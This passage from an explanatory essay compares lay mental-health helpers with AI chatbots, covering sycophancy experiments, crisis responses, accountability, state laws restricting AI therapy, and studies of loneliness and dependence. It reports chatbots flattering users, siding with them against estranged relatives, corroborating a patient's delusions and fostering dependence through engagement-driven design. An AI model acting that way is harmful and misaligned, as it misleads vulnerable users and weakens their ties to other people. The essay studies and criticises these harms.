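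### Agreeing too easily

A helper sometimes has to disagree. If a man says his brother's silence proves that nobody in the family cares about him, a lay helper trained in problem-solving might ask when he last rang his brother. Language models often take the user's side instead, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments on people considering a conflict with someone. In the first, participants read replies in a hypothetical chat, and in the second they chatted live with a model. Compared with people who got less agreeable replies, those who got sycophantic replies were 28% less willing to repair the relationship in the first experiment and 10% less willing in the second. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers as better and were more likely to want to use it again.

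The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain the result. The result is particularly worrying for emotional support, because strengthening social support was the most helpful component in Papola and colleagues' analysis of lay helpers' manuals. A chatbot that makes people less willing to ring an estranged brother works against that component. But the experiments measured people's intentions shortly afterwards, so they don't show whether anyone lost a friend.

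Users' preference for agreement also makes sycophancy hard to remove. Vecchione and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 after users complained that it validated them too much. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not treated the problem as a reason to delay the launch. But less sycophantic models are possible, since the experiments used one for comparison.

In Lee and colleagues' study, some clinicians thought that siding with an upset client helped at first, while others said that growth needs some disagreement. One linked constant agreement to avoidance. A helper has to judge when a person is ready to be challenged, and lay helpers in the successful programmes could discuss that judgement with a supervisor.

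Agreement can do more serious damage when a person is losing touch with reality. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a chatbot that supported a patient's false beliefs. The clinicians thought the chatbot was one of several factors, not the main cause. A lay helper could make the same mistake, but most of the lay helper trials excluded people with psychosis before treatment began, whereas general chatbots don't screen their users.

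### Acting outside the conversation

Depending on the programme, lay helpers phoned or visited people who missed appointments, brought families into treatment, or passed on worries about food and safety to an organisation that could act on them.

Chatbots mostly wait for the user to return, though Therabot's daily prompts and Kai's morning and evening check-ins show that software can contact the user first. It could also notice when someone has gone quiet and, with the user's permission, alert a sister or a clinic. Software could fill these gaps in present products, but an alert helps only if the sister responds or the clinic has a nurse to send. Software also can't see an empty kitchen or a bruise unless the user shows it, and Lee and colleagues' clinicians lacked the facial expressions, pauses and tone of voice they would normally rely on.

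The difference is clearest in emergencies. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026), language models typically give adequate safety information when a test message mentions suicide, but they are less consistent in judging how serious a case is. Their answers also tend to get worse in long exchanges, while most tests start with a new conversation.

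A chatbot can give someone in crisis the right phone number, but that person still has to make the call, the hardest step, when they are least able to take it. A human helper can call the crisis service and stay until someone comes. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration hesitated to recommend a hypothetical prescription chatbot for depression for children, adolescents or people at risk of suicide without a clinician's oversight.

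Automatic alerts might also lead people who like a chatbot for its discretion to confide less in it, because it could contact their family. Lay helpers face the same problem, but they can explain at the first session what they would have to pass on, and the patient knows whom the helper would tell.

### Who answers for mistakes, and who gains from longer use

If a SUMMIT nurse had given harmful advice, her supervisor could have corrected or removed her, and the hospital programme that employed her would have been accountable. General chatbots have no such supervisor. Diel and colleagues mention several lawsuits alleging that chatbots reinforced the suicidal thoughts of users who later died, but no court has yet decided these cases.

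Software cannot be ashamed, lose a licence or go to prison, so it cannot be held accountable. A company or clinician can be accountable for it, as a hospital is for its equipment, so laws and contracts can supply the missing accountability. Supportive accountability, which helps people keep going when a human guides them, is harder to replace.

Lay helpers and chatbot companies also have different incentives. A lay helper in the Indian programme saw each patient six to eight times and then moved on to the next. A chatbot has no last session, and its owner usually gains if people keep coming back. Vecchione and colleagues argue that common features such as human-like cues, automatic validation and the lack of a natural stopping point make commercial chatbots hard to leave. Their 18 participants valued the support, and some kept using chatbots despite worrying about dependence and privacy.

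Private therapists also earn more from longer treatment. A chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra from each message, but it earns more when people renew, and the sycophancy experiments suggest that the replies people return for may not be the ones that help them. A health service that paid for a fixed course of chatbot sessions, or only for improvement, would remove much of this conflict.

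### Which laws now require a human professional

Illinois was among the first states to restrict AI therapy. Its *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, bars people and companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes but remain fully responsible for what it produces. They may not let it make treatment decisions independently, detect clients' emotions or communicate with clients therapeutically. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

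*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) counts seven states with bans by November 2026. The laws differ more than that count suggests, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) and *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey on an app maker's website.

| State | What the law bars | In force |
|---|---|---|
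| Nevada | AI presented as a therapist or doctor, or programmed to do a mental health professional's work | July 2025 |
| Illinois | Therapy by anyone or anything other than a licensed professional | August 2025 |
| Vermont | AI that delivers mental health services independently | June 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Much the same as Illinois | June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | July 2026 |
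| Maine | AI therapy without a licensed professional | July 2026 |
| Colorado | AI therapy chatbots, and some uses of AI by therapists | August 2026 |

Becker's Behavioral Health gives January 2027 as the start date in Rhode Island, but *Rhode Island*, a tracker from the law firm Orrick, gives that date for a separate law on companion chatbots. Utah allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI and don't sell what users type. California's governor vetoed a bill on AI psychotherapy in 2026, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026). Moen found no federal statute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced by legislators in 2026, so more state laws may follow.

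Laws like the one in Illinois protect the professional licence, but the lay helper trials suggest that a licence is not what makes help work. The Illinois Act defines therapy as any service that aims to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health. It exempts religious counselling, and peer support that involves no clinical intervention. On a plain reading, a supervised doula who treats depression with behavioural activation, as some did in the SUMMIT trial, would need the state's authorisation, as would a chatbot's owner.

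The Act also exempts public self-help material that doesn't claim to offer therapy. A general chatbot might therefore fall outside the ban more easily than a therapy product, even though the therapy product is more likely to have a method and clinical staff and to have been tested in a trial. Courts have not yet settled how far the exemption goes.

A second group of laws covers companion chatbots, which offer company more than treatment. Moen counts twelve such laws in eleven states. They require operators to tell users they are talking to AI and to refer people with suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Rhode Island's law also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often their safety protocols were activated. Those reports could help show how common crises are among users, which researchers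 don't currently know.

### Loneliness, dependence and other harms

The chatbot Kai helped lonely students most, so chatbots can be good for lonely people over a few months. Researchers worry about the effects of habitual use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment with 981 adults, most of whom had never used a companion chatbot. Seven of the researchers worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and four at OpenAI.

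Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice. They also assigned each person to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier, socialised less with other people, and had more signs of emotional dependence and compulsive use. These links remained after the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores on the same measures. The link with dependence was the strongest and the one with loneliness was small. Loneliness at the start predicted loneliness at the end far better than chatbot use did.

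The experiment can't show that chatbot use made people lonelier, because participants chose how long they used it. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might feel lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. The experiment also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly overall, but the researchers say holidays or the season could explain both changes.

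The comparison between voice and text is less clear than random assignment would normally make it. Fang and colleagues found slightly less loneliness and dependence with voice after adjusting for time spent. But people assigned to voice also used the chatbot for longer, so the adjustment removed part of the assignment's effect. Diel and colleagues summarise the experiment as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions. The safest conclusion is that five minutes a day of any version did little, and that people who chose to use it much more were worse off for unknown reasons.

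In a study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice, anxiety and depression at the first survey predicted dependence on chatbots at the second, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. If that pattern holds more widely, dependence is often a sign that someone is already struggling. A supervised helper who noticed it could ask why, whereas a company that counts it as engagement has no reason to.

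Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on harm from chatbots. They found 22 types of harm in the 32 papers that discussed risks in general without collecting data. The risks mentioned most often were poor data security, false information and bias, followed by sycophancy, dependence and unsuitable responses to severe illness. The reviewers concluded that it is still unclear how often these harms occur and how they affect users.

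The evidence was weakest for the most serious feared harms. Of seven papers on chatbots and psychosis, six were theoretical. Most studies of dependence surveyed people only once, often with questionnaires that were adapted from research on smartphone or internet addiction and haven't been checked against clinical diagnoses. One survey suggested that few regular users encounter harmful content. The reviewers deliberately excluded papers on benefits, so the length of their list doesn't mean that chatbots do more harm than good.

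Even rare harms could be important because so many people use chatbots, and tests of single replies may miss them. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that harm usually builds up over days or weeks, through lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people, even when no individual message is unsafe. A lay helper who meets the same person every week has a chance to notice these changes.

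AI products can also disappear. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who compared the loss to a death. Some tried to recreate their companion with other chatbots. Human helpers leave too, but patients in the lay helper programmes knew from the start roughly when their sessions would end.

### Does care have to cost the carer something?

Some people would object to AI support even if chatbots had good methods, supervision and safe replies. They think that care has to cost the carer something:

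1. To care about someone is, in part, to be willing to give something up for them.
2. A neighbour who listens for an hour gives up an hour she could have spent on something else.
3. A chatbot gives up nothing, because it doesn't tire and can talk to a million other people at the same time.
4. So a chatbot's attention is not care, however kind its words are.

The argument also explains why the difference might matter to the person being helped. When a neighbour spends an hour with a depressed man, her time is evidence that she thinks he is worth it. If he believes that he is a burden, he has a reason to doubt that belief when she comes back the following week despite having other things to do. A chatbot would have given the same patient reply to anybody. Herbener and Damholdt's genuineness gap rests on a similar idea, though they stress the helper's real opinion of the patient more than what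 the helper gives up.

One objection is that a person can care without sacrificing anything. A grandfather who loves reading to his granddaughter gives up nothing he would rather be doing, and he still cares about her. Supporters of the argument can answer that he would give something up if she needed it. Care requires this willingness, and actual sacrifices are only the best evidence for it. This answer improves the first premise but doesn't support the claim that the chatbot cares, since there is no good reason to think it would give up anything for a user.

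The best reply is that chatbots don't care, but help doesn't always have to come from someone who does. An indifferent but competent instructor could still guide someone through exposure exercises. Some people even hold back from seeking help because of the strain it would put on the carer. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants said of loved ones that "you still don't want to be a burden", and another worried that friends get tired of somebody who always complains. Such people might tell a chatbot something they would never tell a person, because the conversation burdens nobody.

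This reply works well for exercises and putting a worry into words. It works less well for loneliness, since a lonely person often wants to matter to someone. The participant who worried about tiring friends also wished for a person to talk to instead of a bot. Confiding in a chatbot at midnight may make the night easier without changing that wish.

Trials haven't settled whether the missing care affects recovery. The Stockholm trial couldn't settle this because the feedback itself may have added little. A better test would repeat the phone calls to isolated older adults, with one group called by humans, one by an AI that they know is an AI, and one not called at all. If attention relieves loneliness because it takes a person's time and effort, the human callers should reduce loneliness clearly more than the AI does, even when both ask the same questions.
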